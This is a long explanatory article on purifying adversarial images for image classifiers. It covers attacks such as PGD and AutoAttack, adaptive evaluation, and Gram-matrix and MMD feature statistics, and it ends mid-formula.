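# Purifying adversarial images by matching feature statistics at intermediate layers

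## What is an adversarial image, and what does it mean to purify one?

An adversarial image is a picture that an attacker has altered slightly, often too faintly for a person to notice, so that an image classifier mislabels it. An image classifier is a program that gives each picture one label from a fixed list. Purification is a defence that changes a possibly attacked picture before classification so that the classifier labels it correctly. Some purifiers compare the numbers a picture produces at a neural network's middle stages with summaries of the same numbers for clean pictures. They then adjust the picture, or the numbers themselves, to bring the numbers closer to those summaries.

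### From pixels to class scores

A colour image is a grid of pixels with three values each, on a scale from 0 to 255 (or 0 to 1 after division by 255). Each picture in CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 60,000 photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels and therefore 3,072 values. ImageNet, the other important benchmark for this subject, has larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

Most classifiers in this field are convolutional networks. A convolutional layer slides small grids of learned weights, called filters, across the image. At each position, a filter multiplies the values beneath it by its weights and adds up the products, and a simple function then sets negative sums to zero. Each filter produces a grid of numbers, called a feature map, with high values where the filter's pattern occurs. Each feature map is one channel of the layer's output. The next layer's filters run over all the channels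 together, so they respond to combinations of patterns.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used a network for handwritten digits that is small enough to describe layer by layer. The first layer applies 32 filters to a 28 × 28 greyscale image and produces 32 feature maps, which a pooling step shrinks to 14 × 14 by keeping the largest value in each 2 × 2 block. The second layer produces 64 maps, and pooling shrinks them to 7 × 7. A layer of 1,024 units combines all of these values, and a final layer uses the result to compute ten class scores. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities, and the label is the class with the highest probability.

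An intermediate layer is any stage between the pixels and the final scores. Defences that match feature statistics take their reference statistics from these layers. These can be simple, such as the mean of each channel over many clean images, or richer, such as Gram matrices and kernel distances.

### A small change inside a budget

An adversarial image is a clean image x plus a perturbation d that makes a classifier c give a label other than the true label y, so that c(x + d) ≠ y. Every pixel value must stay in the legal range, and the size of d must not exceed a perturbation budget ε. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) sets out the three usual measures of size. The L0 norm counts the pixels that changed. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the two images, which stays small when many pixels change a little. The L∞ norm is the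 largest change to any single value, regardless of how many values change. The most common setting on CIFAR-10 is an L∞ budget of 8/255, which lets the attacker change every value of every pixel by up to 8 steps out of 255.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used a linear score, the sum of each pixel value times a weight, to explain why such small changes can fool a classifier. The attacker raises each value by ε where the weight is positive and lowers it by ε where the weight is negative, so every change raises the score. With 3,072 values, an ε of 8/255 and weights all of size 0.02 (an invented figure), the score moves by about 1.9. Changes of the same size with random signs would typically move it by about 0.035, because most of them would cancel. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave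 linearly enough for the same method to work.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way to find d. It needs a loss, a number that is large when the classifier is wrong. The usual choice is the cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the true label. Each round of the attack computes

x(new) = Π[ x(old) + α · sign(∇L) ]

where ∇L is the gradient, the list of how fast the loss rises with each pixel value; α is the step size; and Π puts any value that has left the budget or the legal range back at the nearest permitted value.

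With the settings that Mądry and colleagues used in training, an attack on a CIFAR-10 photograph of a cat takes seven steps of 2 and can change each colour value by at most 8. One colour value might be 120 in the clean image (the pixel numbers are made up), so the attacker can set it anywhere from 112 to 128. The attack starts at a random point in that range, say 117. A forward pass through the network gives the probability of "cat" and hence the loss, and a backward pass gives the gradient for all 3,072 colour values. The gradient for this value is positive, so the attacker raises it to 119, and moves the other values up or down by 2 according to the signs of their own gradients. The next four steps raise it to 127. The sixth would raise it to 129, but Π returns it to 128. By the seventh step, the other pixels have changed enough to flip the sign of the gradient, and the value ends at 126.

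Ordinary classifiers are highly vulnerable to adversarial images. *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (Chen and Lu, 2025) lists an undefended CIFAR-10 network that correctly labels 94.78% of clean images but none of the images attacked with PGD at 8/255.

Four attacks recur in the literature on purification:

- FGSM, the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, takes a single step of the full size ε along the sign of the gradient.
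- PGD takes many smaller steps and returns to the budget after each.
- The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, by trading the size of d against a loss.
- AutoAttack runs two self-tuning versions of PGD, a search for minimal perturbations called FAB, and Square Attack, which queries the classifier without using gradients.

Croce and Hein (2020) built AutoAttack, an ensemble of attacks, because plain PGD can fail without any sign that it has. Their paper, *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traces some failures to the fixed step size and others to the cross-entropy loss. When a classifier is almost certain of the true label, the gradient of that loss rounds to zero, so PGD has no direction in which to change the image. The classifier then appears robust even though it is no harder to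 fool. They tested more than 50 published models with a version of AutoAttack that takes slightly more computation, and for all but one, they found lower accuracy than the original paper had reported.

### What a purifier has to achieve

A purifier is a map P that takes an image and returns an image. Chen and Lu give the definition in two conditions:

c(P(x + d)) = c(x) and c(P(x)) = c(x)

After purification, the classifier must give an attacked image the same label it would give the clean original, and a clean image must keep its label. The second condition matters because the purifier usually cannot distinguish attacked images from clean ones. In both cases the target is c(x), the classifier's label for the clean image x, so a purifier is not expected to correct mistakes the classifier makes on clean images.

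Some papers set a stricter goal than recovering the correct label. *PurSAMERE* (Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues, 2026) states the objective as P(x + d) ≈ x, which means recovering the clean image, and *DBLP* (2025) requires both closeness to the clean image and the correct label. Recovering the image perfectly would also recover the label, but it is much harder. On the 0–255 scale with a budget of 8, each value in an attacked image could have started at any of up to 17 whole numbers. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so there are up to 17 to the power of 3,072 candidate originals. Knowing what photographs look like rules out nearly all of them, but is unlikely to leave only one. Recovering the label only requires a purified image that the classifier assigns to the right class.

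Pixel distance is a poor guide to whether purification restores the correct label, as Chen and Lu's ImageNet results show. DiffPure is a purifier that adds random noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic pictures. Its output has a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 25.50 decibels relative to the original, which is a typical error of about 13 or 14 steps out of 255 per value. The attacker's budget was 4 steps. The purified image is therefore further from the original, pixel for pixel, than the attacked image was, yet the classifier labels 67.11% of attacked images correctly after purification (a figure that Chen and Lu took from earlier work). DDA, a diffusion method built to repair ordinary corruptions such as blur, comes equally close to the original, at 25.51 decibels, but its accuracy on attacked images is 1.37%. This is one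 reason to try measuring distance between features instead.

There is still a limit to how much a purifier can safely change an image. *PixelDefend* (Song, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017), an early purifier, searched within a small L∞ distance of the input for an image to which a generative model assigned a higher probability. The perturbation survives if that distance is too small, but the picture may turn into something else if it is too large. Song and colleagues set the distance somewhat above the attack budget they expected. The same tradeoff applies to the amount of noise in purifiers that add it, and *NADD* (2026) calls it "purification error" when too much noise changes the label.

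The main alternative to purification is adversarial training, which changes the classifier instead of the image. Mądry and colleagues attacked each batch of training images with PGD and trained the network on the results, so that it learned to classify images correctly under the worst perturbation the attack could find. Their CIFAR-10 network reached 45.8% accuracy against a 20-step PGD attack with full access to its weights, but its accuracy on clean images was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training. Adversarial training also requires extra computation during training, and the protection it gives depends on the perturbations used. Purification needs no retraining, so it can protect a classifier already in use, including an adversarially trained one, but it adds computation for every image classified. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness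 of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, timed nine defences that do extra computation on each test image, most of them purifiers, and found that classification took between 2 and 518 times as long.

### What the attacker knows

The PGD attack above used the gradient of c, so it maximises the loss of c(x + d). If a purifier P processes the image first, the deployed system computes c(P(x + d)), and the attack is called defence-unaware because it ignores P. An adaptive attack maximises the loss of the whole system. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is completely specified, by an attacker who uses knowledge of the defence and is limited only by the agreed constraints, such as the budget.

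Defence-unaware results are useful for describing an attacker who has the classifier's weights, perhaps because the model is public, but does not know about the purifier. They do not show that the defended system is robust, because the defence then depends on keeping the purifier secret.

An attack on the whole system needs a gradient through P, which can be hard to obtain. Some purifiers contain steps with no useful derivative, such as rounding or JPEG compression. Others run a long optimisation for each image, and the gradient can vanish or explode on the way back through it. Athalye and colleagues introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) to get around these problems. The attacker runs the real purifier on the forward pass, but replaces it on the backward pass with a smooth function that behaves similarly. Since a purifier returns something close to its input, the simplest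 replacement is the identity function, whose derivative is 1. The attacker then computes z = P(x + d), takes the gradient of the classifier's loss at z, and applies that gradient to x + d as though P were absent. Each step is slightly wrong, but the errors tend to average out over many steps. Athalye and colleagues used this method to reduce PixelDefend's accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 from a claimed 46% to 9%.

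The forward pass has to be the real one. When they used the stand-in in both directions against PixelDefend, the attack was completely ineffective.

Randomness is the other obstacle. If P adds fresh noise on every run, the gradient from one run reflects only that draw of the noise, and the attack may fail on the next. With expectation over transformation (EoT), the attacker runs the purifier several times on the same image, computes a gradient each time and steps along the mean. The resulting perturbation generally works across different draws. Attackers often combine EoT with BPDA, and the computation required grows with the number of draws.

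BPDA is an approximation, and Croce and colleagues warn that the identity version can be weak against purifiers with many iterations, as many of those that optimise an image towards target statistics are. Exact gradients are better where memory allows. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) computes them through the entire purification process, using memory that does not grow with the number of steps. The adaptive attack in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) also differentiates exactly through every denoising step, averages over the noise, and uses BPDA only for JPEG compression. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got around thirteen published defences, even though the designers of nearly all of them had already tried some adaptive attack. They concluded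 that such attacks need tuning to each defence by hand.

### Reading the two accuracies together

Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked images that the system labels correctly with the defence switched on. Robust accuracy is the share of attacked images that it labels correctly, for a stated attack and perturbation budget. The measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value, since a stronger attack might find a perturbation that this one missed.

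Either figure alone can mislead. The numbers in this table are invented, for a problem with ten equally common classes.

| Invented system | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Overall, 1 image in 100 attacked | Overall, half attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 95% | 0% | 94.1% | 47.5% |
| Purifier A | 94% | 40% | 93.5% | 67.0% |
| Purifier B | 70% | 68% | 70.0% | 69.0% |
| Purifier C | 10% | 10% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

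Purifier B has the best robust accuracy but would be a bad choice almost anywhere, because it mislabels three clean images in ten. It is more accurate overall than A only when more than about 46% of incoming images are attacks. Purifier C replaces every input with the same photograph of a cat, so no attack can lower its accuracy, but it is useless. Even A, which looks like a good choice, does worse than no defence until about one image in 40 is an attack, though an operator may care far more about the attacked images than about the rest. Some papers, including Chen and Lu's, report the plain average of the two accuracies, which amounts to assuming that half of all images are attacks.

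A purifier can leave a classifier more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. Chen and Lu found this when they tested DISCO, a purifier trained to turn attacked images back into clean ones, on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 classes. The undefended classifier had a clean accuracy of 81.66%. With DISCO, clean accuracy was 69.78% and robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 76.91%. Chen and Lu suggest that DISCO mainly learned to restore attacked images and handles clean ones less well. But the result is possible only because the attack was defence-unaware. A perturbation of zero is always within the budget, so an attacker who knew about DISCO could have lowered accuracy further by submitting the images unaltered.

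## How do Gram matrices and kernel distances compare two sets of features?

A purifier that works with features must measure how far an image's features are from those of clean images. Subtracting feature maps value by value only makes sense if both images show the same thing in the same place, and a purifier does not have the clean original. Most methods therefore ignore position and treat an image's features as an unordered collection. Several of their measures come from neural style transfer, which repaints a photograph in the style of a painting by giving it the painting's feature statistics at several intermediate layers.

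### Means, variances and Gram matrices

Let F be a matrix with one row for each of a layer's N channels and one column for each of its M positions, so that F_ip is the value of channel i at position p. Each row is a flattened feature map. Each column, f_p, is a feature vector that lists the responses of all the filters at one place in the image. For example, the last convolutional layer of VGG-19, an ImageNet classifier often used in style transfer, has 512 channels on a 14 × 14 grid, so its F has 512 rows and 196 columns.

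The mean and variance of channel i are

μ_i = (1/M) Σ_p F_ip and σ_i² = (1/M) Σ_p (F_ip − μ_i)²

These describe each channel separately. The Gram matrix, G = FFᵀ, also relates the channels to each other. Its entry for channels i and j is

G_ij = Σ_p F_ip F_jp

which is large when both channels have high values at the same positions.

Suppose a layer has two positions and two channels, one for vertical edges and one for horizontal edges. Image F has a vertical edge at the first position and a horizontal edge at the second. Image S has both edges at the first position, where they form a corner, and nothing at the second.

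| | F, position 1 | F, position 2 | S, position 1 | S, position 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 1 (vertical edges) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Channel 2 (horizontal edges) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Both channels have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25 in both images, so a method that matches means and variances cannot distinguish F from S. No other per-channel statistic would help, because every channel has one 1 and one 0 in each image. The Gram matrices do differ, since FFᵀ has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), while SSᵀ has rows (1, 1) and (1, 1). The two off-diagonal entries each differ by 1, so the squared Gram difference, the sum of squared differences over all entries, is 2.

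There are also cases where the Gram matrices agree and the means and variances do not. Risser, Wilmot and Barnes (2017), in *Stable and Controllable Neural Texture Synthesis and Style Transfer Using Histogram Losses*, start from the identity

G/M = C + μμᵀ

where C is the covariance matrix of the channels and μ is the vector of their means. Each diagonal entry of G/M is σ_i² + μ_i², so a higher mean can make up for a lower variance. Their example has one channel. A feature map that equals 0.707 everywhere has a mean of 0.707 and a variance of 0. A feature map that is 0 at half of its positions and 1 at the rest has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25. G/M is 0.5 for both. Risser and colleagues blame this ambiguity for the uneven brightness and contrast of textures that earlier methods generated by matching Gram matrices.

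### Kernels and maximum mean discrepancy

A kernel k(x, y) scores the similarity of two feature vectors. Li, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Demystifying Neural Style Transfer*, used three:

- The linear kernel is the inner product x·y.
- The polynomial kernel is (x·y + c)², where c is a constant. With c = 0 it is the quadratic kernel, (x·y)².
- The Gaussian kernel is exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²). It equals 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate that depends on the bandwidth σ.

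The squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the columns of F and the columns of S is

MMD² = mean of k(f_p, f_q) + mean of k(s_p, s_q) − 2 × mean of k(f_p, s_q)

where each mean runs over all M² pairs of positions. If the two images have the same collection of feature vectors, then a vector is on average as similar to the other image's vectors as to its own image's, and the terms cancel.

This is a squared distance because each of these kernels is an inner product, k(x, y) = φ(x)·φ(y), where φ is a function that turns a feature vector into another list of numbers. MMD is the straight-line distance between the average of φ over F and the average of φ over S. For the linear kernel, φ(x) is x, so MMD is the distance between the two vectors of channel means, which is zero for the edges and the corner. For the Gaussian kernel, φ(x) is infinitely long, but it never has to be computed because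 the formula only uses k. The name comes from an equivalent definition, given in *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026), in which MMD is the largest gap between a function's mean over one distribution and its mean over the other, across all functions in a class that the kernel determines.

### Why matching Gram matrices minimises an MMD

Style transfer used Gram matrices successfully for some time before anyone could explain why they capture style. Li and colleagues then proved, just by reordering the terms of a sum, that matching Gram matrices is the same as minimising the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) with the quadratic kernel.

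Let G = FFᵀ and H = SSᵀ. The squared Gram difference expands to

Σ_ij (G_ij − H_ij)² = Σ_ij G_ij² + Σ_ij H_ij² − 2 Σ_ij G_ij H_ij

Each Gram entry is itself a sum over positions, so the last sum on the right is

Σ_ij G_ij H_ij = Σ_ij (Σ_p F_ip F_jp)(Σ_q S_iq S_jq)

Now fix a pair of positions, p and q, and add up over the channels first. The factor F_ip S_iq depends only on i and the factor F_jp S_jq depends only on j, so the double sum over i and j splits into a product of two sums. Both are equal to the inner product f_p·s_q. Therefore

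Σ_ij G_ij H_ij = Σ_pq (f_p·s_q)²

The same steps turn the first two sums into Σ_pq (f_p·f_q)² and Σ_pq (s_p·s_q)². Together, the three sums equal M² times MMD² with the kernel (x·y)².

The usual style loss divides the squared Gram difference by 4N²M², so it equals MMD²/(4N²). The constant factor does not affect which image has the lowest loss. If the two images have different numbers of positions, the equivalence still holds once each Gram matrix is divided by the number of positions in its own image.

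For the edges and the corner, the kernel sums are:

- Within F, f₁·f₁ and f₂·f₂ are both 1 and the mixed products are 0, so the squares add up to 2.
- Within S, s₁·s₁ is 2, which gives 4 when squared, and every product with s₂ is 0. The sum is 4.
- Between F and S, f₁·s₁ and f₂·s₁ are both 1 and the products with s₂ are 0. The sum is 2.

The total is 2 + 4 − 2×2 = 2, where the second factor in 2×2 is the sum between F and S. This equals the squared Gram difference, and dividing it by M² = 4 gives an MMD² of 0.5.

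*Style is a Distribution of Features* (Huang and Gupta, 2020) writes out φ for the quadratic kernel. With two channels, it is φ(x) = (x₁², x₂², √2·x₁x₂). Its average is (0.5, 0.5, 0) over F and (0.5, 0.5, 0.707) over S, and the squared distance between these averages is again 0.5. All of the difference comes from the product term, which is nonzero only where both kinds of edge occur together.

The result depends on counting each vector's similarity to itself. Statisticians often prefer an unbiased estimate of MMD², which leaves out these self-pairs and averages over the remaining M(M − 1) pairs. For the edges and the corner, it gives 0 + 0 − 1 = −1, which is impossible for a true squared distance but normal for an unbiased estimate from very few samples. With 196 positions, only one within-image pair in 196 is a self-pair, so the two estimates are usually much closer.

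The equivalence can also save a lot of computation. An early layer of VGG-19 has 64 channels and 224 × 224 positions, so the kernel sum within a single image covers about 2.5 billion pairs of positions, while the Gram matrix has 4,096 entries. The Gaussian kernel has no such shortcut, and Li and colleagues computed it on only a sample of M pairs.

### Different features with zero distance

Every statistic described so far is a sum or average over positions, so reordering the columns of F changes none of them. Swapping the two columns of F puts the horizontal edge first and the vertical edge second. The squared Euclidean distance between the original and the swapped version is 4, while the squared distance between the original and S is 2. Under value-by-value subtraction, the corner is therefore closer to F than a rearranged copy of F is. The copy has the same Gram matrix as F, which is helpful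 if the reference is a different photograph, but it also means that an image's layout could change completely without affecting the Gram distance.

Other changes besides reordering also preserve a Gram matrix. If Q is an orthogonal matrix, meaning QQᵀ is the identity, then FQ has the same Gram matrix as F, because FQQᵀFᵀ = FFᵀ. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2019) note in *Diversified Arbitrary Style Transfer via Deep Feature Perturbation* that infinitely many feature maps can share one Gram matrix, and they use random orthogonal matrices to produce many different pictures in the same style.

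How much a Gram matrix leaves out depends on the layer. At the early VGG-19 layer, F has about 3.2 million values and the Gram matrix has only 2,080 distinct entries. At the last convolutional layer, the Gram matrix has 131,328 distinct entries, more than the 100,352 values in F, so it is hardly a summary. It determines F except for the choice of Q.

The quadratic kernel also ignores sign. For example, Huang and Gupta point out that a set of features that are all 1 has the same Gram matrix as a set that are all −1. This can happen only if a method reads the features before the layer sets negative values to zero. Huang and Gupta found that Gram-based style transfer worked much worse on a version of VGG-19 with batch normalisation, which standardises each channel to a mean of zero, and they suspect that ignoring sign is a major reason.

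A kernel is "characteristic" if an MMD of zero guarantees that two distributions are equal. The Gaussian kernel has this property, as Sriperumbudur, Gretton and colleagues (2009), in *Hilbert Space Embeddings and Metrics on Probability Measures*, explain. The linear kernel does not, since any two distributions with equal means have an MMD of zero. Nor does the polynomial kernel with c = 1, for which

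MMD² = 2‖μ_F − μ_S‖² + ‖G/M − H/M‖²

where μ_F and μ_S are the vectors of channel means, and the last term is the squared Gram difference after dividing both matrices by M. This kernel corrects the ambiguity that Risser and colleagues found, because it compares the means as well as the Gram matrices, but it captures nothing beyond second moments, the averages of products of two values. More generally, a polynomial kernel of degree p with a positive constant captures moments up to the p-th, according to *Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions* (2016).

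Li and colleagues state that MMD is zero only for equal distributions, but they don't mention this condition on the kernel. Kalischek, Wegner and Schindler (2021), in *In the light of feature distributions*, point out that the quadratic kernel doesn't meet the condition, and therefore neither does the Gram matrix. They drew 10,000 numbers from each of two differently shaped distributions and used gradient descent to move one set towards the other. Neither MMD with a simple kernel nor matching the mean and variance could align the sets, but matching the first five moments brought them close together. But their method for images compares higher moments one channel at a time, so it would not distinguish the edges from the corner.

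The Gaussian kernel does distinguish those two images. With σ² = 1, the average squared distance between a column of F and a column of S, MMD² is about 0.155. But a characteristic kernel only guarantees that different distributions have a nonzero distance. Sriperumbudur and colleagues prove that for a broad class of kernels, clearly different distributions can have an MMD arbitrarily close to zero if they differ only in fine-grained variation. If the bandwidth σ is much larger than the distances between feature vectors, MMD² is approximately ‖μ_F − μ_S‖²/σ², so the Gaussian kernel compares little more than means.

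The choice of network can also make the Gram distance less sensitive to some changes. In *Rethinking and Improving the Robustness of Image Style Transfer*, Wang, Li and Vasconcelos (2021) found that a few channels dominate the deep layers of ResNets, a family of classifiers whose residual connections add each block's input to its output. VGG's activity is much more even. Squaring amplifies the imbalance between channels. If one channel's values are 100 times larger than another's, its diagonal Gram entry is 10,000 times larger, and the same percentage change in that entry adds 100 million times as much to the squared Gram difference. A perturbation that mostly affected the quieter channels would therefore barely change the distance. Wang, Li and Vasconcelos smoothed the activations with a softmax before computing the Gram matrices, which greatly improved style transfer with ResNets.

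### Positions or whole images as samples

In the calculations above, each sample is a position, so a single image supplies M samples. Li and colleagues contrast this with domain adaptation, which adapts a model to a new kind of data and treats each whole image as one sample. A batch of 128 images then provides 128 vectors per layer, each of which might hold an image's complete feature maps or just its channel means.

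A defence that treats positions as samples can process images one at a time. But the statistical theory of MMD assumes that samples are independent, and the 196 feature vectors are not, because nearby positions respond to overlapping patches of the image.

When each sample is a whole image, the feature vectors can preserve layout, but the distance compares only whole batches, not individual images. Suppose a purifier turned every cat in a batch into a dog and every dog into a cat. If there were equal numbers of each, the batch's features could have the same distribution as before, giving an MMD of zero even though every label was wrong. A denoiser trained on this MMD therefore needs something else to tie each output to its own input.

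Reference statistics can combine the two approaches. Averaging G/M over many clean images gives the same matrix as computing it from all their positions pooled into one sample. But a single clean photograph will not match that average, because a ship at sea has different textures from a frog on a leaf. A purifier that reduced the distance to zero would remove some of what makes the picture recognisable.

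### A comparison of the distances in attacks

Li and colleagues tried style transfer with all three kernels and by matching means and standard deviations, then judged the pictures by eye. Every version gave satisfactory results, so they concluded that style transfer does not need the second-order products in the Gram matrix. Gao, Cheng and colleagues (2021) made a more demanding comparison in *Feature Space Targeted Attacks by Statistic Alignment*, because they measured whether a classifier changed its label.

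The Pair-wise and Global-wise Alignment Attacks both perturb a clean image so that its features at one intermediate layer move closer to those of a selected photograph of the target class. The pair-wise attack measures the distance between the two sets of features using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) with a linear, quadratic or Gaussian kernel. The global-wise attack compares the mean and variance of each channel. An earlier method, used as a baseline, minimises the Euclidean distance between the features.

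Gao and colleagues attacked 5,000 ImageNet photographs, five from each class, with 20 steps and an L∞ budget of 0.07, or about 18/255. They computed each perturbation on one network and tested it on another, using all twelve ordered pairs of VGG-19, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and Inception-v3. An attack succeeds if the second network assigns the image the target label. The table shows success rates as percentages.

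| Distance | Runner-up target, mean of 12 pairs | Runner-up target, DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 | Random target, mean of 12 pairs | Random target, ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 15.1 | 18.9 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| Mean and variance | 21.0 | 28.4 | 1.5 | 3.9 |
| MMD, Gaussian kernel | 18.8 | 26.6 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| MMD, linear kernel | 23.5 | 34.4 | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| MMD, quadratic kernel | 25.5 | 38.0 | 2.4 | 7.4 |

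The runner-up target is the label that the classifier ranks second for the clean image, which makes it the easiest one to reach.

This is only indirect evidence about defence, because the attacker moves an image's features a long way towards another class, guided by a photograph of that class, while a purifier has to reverse a small change without knowing the right class. The results show that reducing these distances can change an image's label, even in a network that the attacker did not use. This could also harm a purifier, because reference statistics from the wrong class might pull an image towards the wrong label. Huang and Gupta saw a milder form of this problem in style transfer. When they matched deep layers with the Wasserstein distance, which measures the least work needed to move one set of feature vectors onto another, content from the painting began to appear in the photograph.

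The quadratic kernel had the highest success rate of the five distances in all twelve pairs, for both kinds of target. This suggests that the combinations of channels in the Gram matrix carry information about class that means and variances miss. The Gaussian kernel did worst of the four statistical distances in every pair with the runner-up target, even though it is the only one of the three kernels that is characteristic, meaning that its distance can tell any two distributions apart. Gao and colleagues tried only one rule for setting its bandwidth, so a different choice might have helped.

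They also varied the constant c in the polynomial kernel from 0 to 2. The attack was strongest at c = 0, where the kernel contains only second-order terms. With DenseNet-121 as the source and the runner-up as the target, its success rate was 37.0% on VGG-19, 24.0% on Inception-v3 and 37.8% on ResNet-50. Raising c gives more weight to the difference in means, and this weakened the attack until the rates levelled off at about c = 1.3. Averaged over the whole range, the rates were 30.8%, 19.7% and 32.1%, close to what the linear kernel achieved by matching means alone.

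An ordinary attack on the class scores sometimes did better than feature matching. For perturbations computed on DenseNet-121 and tested on ResNet-50, the ordinary attack, multi-step FGSM with momentum, reached the runner-up label 52.8% of the time, compared with 38.0% for the quadratic kernel. Feature matching did better for less plausible targets. When the target was the label the classifier ranked 100th, the quadratic kernel succeeded 11.2% of the time and the ordinary attack 5.2%.

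The absolute rates are now out of date. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) reports a 19.0% success rate with random targets for an ordinary cross-entropy attack from DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50, and 50.7% after a further stage of fine-tuning. The quadratic kernel's rate on the same pair was 6.1% in 2021. Some of the gap may come from the number of steps, since Gao and colleagues used 20 and the benchmark in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) uses 300 for targeted attacks. The ranking of the distances matters more for purification than the rates, but it too might change with more steps.

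Gao and colleagues also tested different choices of sample and layer. Using each channel's whole feature map as a sample, instead of each position's feature vector, lowered success rates at every layer they tried. The best layer depended on the network that produced the perturbation, and hardly at all on the network under attack. In DenseNet-121, where layers were numbered from 0 near the input to 24, deeper layers worked better, and layer 23 was best for random targets. The other three networks did best at intermediate depths: layer 11 of 16 in ResNet-50, 10 of 17 in VGG-19 and 8 of 14 in Inception-v3.

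## Do small perturbations shift the statistics inside a network, and where?

Matching feature statistics can undo an attack only if the attack shifted those statistics. The shift must also be distinguishable from the ordinary differences between photographs, because a purifier never has the clean original to compare with.

### Attacks can make images more alike

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Statistics with Uncertainty Help Adversarial Robustness*, argue that an attack reduces the differences between images. For image i, let μ_i be the mean of its features and σ_i² their variance, and let μ′_i and σ′_i² be the same quantities after the attack. They state three propositions about a set of images, each of which holds "with a high probability":

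- var(μ′) ≤ var(μ), so the images' means lie closer together.
- E(σ′²) ≤ E(σ²), so the average image has flatter features.
- var(σ′²) ≤ var(σ²), so the images' variances also lie closer together.

The proofs assume that every attacked image lies in the convex hull of the clean images, meaning it is a weighted average of them, and that the attack leaves the average of the means unchanged. Wang and colleagues expect the first assumption to hold for classifiers that already have some robustness, because an attack on them pushes an image towards another class. The propositions are plausible because blending several photographs reduces contrast, and different blends of the same photographs resemble each other.

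Averaging does not always shrink these spreads, though. Suppose four images have means of −1, 0, 0 and 1, and an attack changes these to −0.9, −0.9, 0.9 and 0.9. Each new value is a weighted average of the old ones and the overall mean is still 0, but the variance rises from 0.5 to 0.81. The proofs establish that both spreads shrink only in the limit, where endless averaging merges all the images into one. For attacks of realistic size, they offer only an argument that the tendency is the same.

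The convex hull assumption is doubtful for ordinary classifiers. A perturbation that changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8 steps has a length of about 443. Clean CIFAR-10 images have a standard deviation of about 60 steps along a random direction, and no weighted average of clean images can lie further out than the most extreme one. A perturbation that resembled random noise would therefore almost certainly leave the hull. Attacks on adversarially trained classifiers tend to make smoother, more picture-like changes, which fit the assumption better. The proofs treat each image as a list of numbers, so applying them to an intermediate layer requires assuming that the layer's features stay in a convex hull too.

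The measurements agree with the propositions for one robust network, an adversarially trained PreAct ResNet-18. Wang and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 images with 100 steps of PGD at 8/255 and, separately, with the L2 version of the Carlini-Wagner attack. They averaged each image's feature means and standard deviations over 512 channels, the width of the last block in a ResNet-18. Both attacks narrowed the distributions of both statistics. Under PGD, the centre of the means hardly moved while their spread shrank with each step, and the standard deviations became smaller and more alike. The paper shows these results as density curves without effect sizes, and the averaging could hide larger shifts in individual channels that cancel out.

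The simplest purifiers can make this kind of shift worse. Suppose a channel's mean is 0.5 on average over clean images and 0.9 for one particular photograph, and an attack lowers the photograph's mean to 0.8 (all invented figures). A purifier that pulls every image towards the clean average would lower it further. Wang and colleagues instead use a module that adds noise to the statistics to widen their spread again.

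### Why early kernel tests missed the attacks

Researchers have disagreed since 2017 about whether maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can reveal an attack. Grosse and colleagues used an MMD test to detect adversarial images, but Carlini and Wagner found that it usually failed to distinguish them from clean ones. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, reproduced the failure on CIFAR-10 and then repaired the test. (This is a different team from the designers of the alignment attacks in the previous section.)

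The original test compares a set of clean images with a suspect set. The tester computes the MMD between the two sets, then pools the images and repeatedly splits them at random into two new sets, computing the MMD each time. The tester declares the original sets different if their MMD is larger than 95% of the values from the random splits. Two clean sets should then cause a false alarm 5% of the time. The test's power is the share of attacked sets it flags.

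Gao and colleagues identify three problems with the earlier work. First, it used a Gaussian kernel, which gives no special weight to the aspects of an image that an attack changes, so the test needs many images to find a difference. Second, it did not tune the kernel's bandwidth. Third, shuffling is valid only if the images are independent, and attacked images may not be. For example, an attacker might make several versions of one photograph or attack the same images the classifier trained on. When Gao and colleagues attacked each photograph four times with Square Attack at a budget of 20/255, a kernel-based measure of dependence was 14% higher than for natural images.

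The first two problems can explain why the test missed attacks. Dependence instead causes too many false alarms, so even a positive result would have been unreliable.

The repaired test, SAMMD, uses the kernel

k(x, y) = [(1 − w) κ(φ(x), φ(y)) + w] q(x, y)

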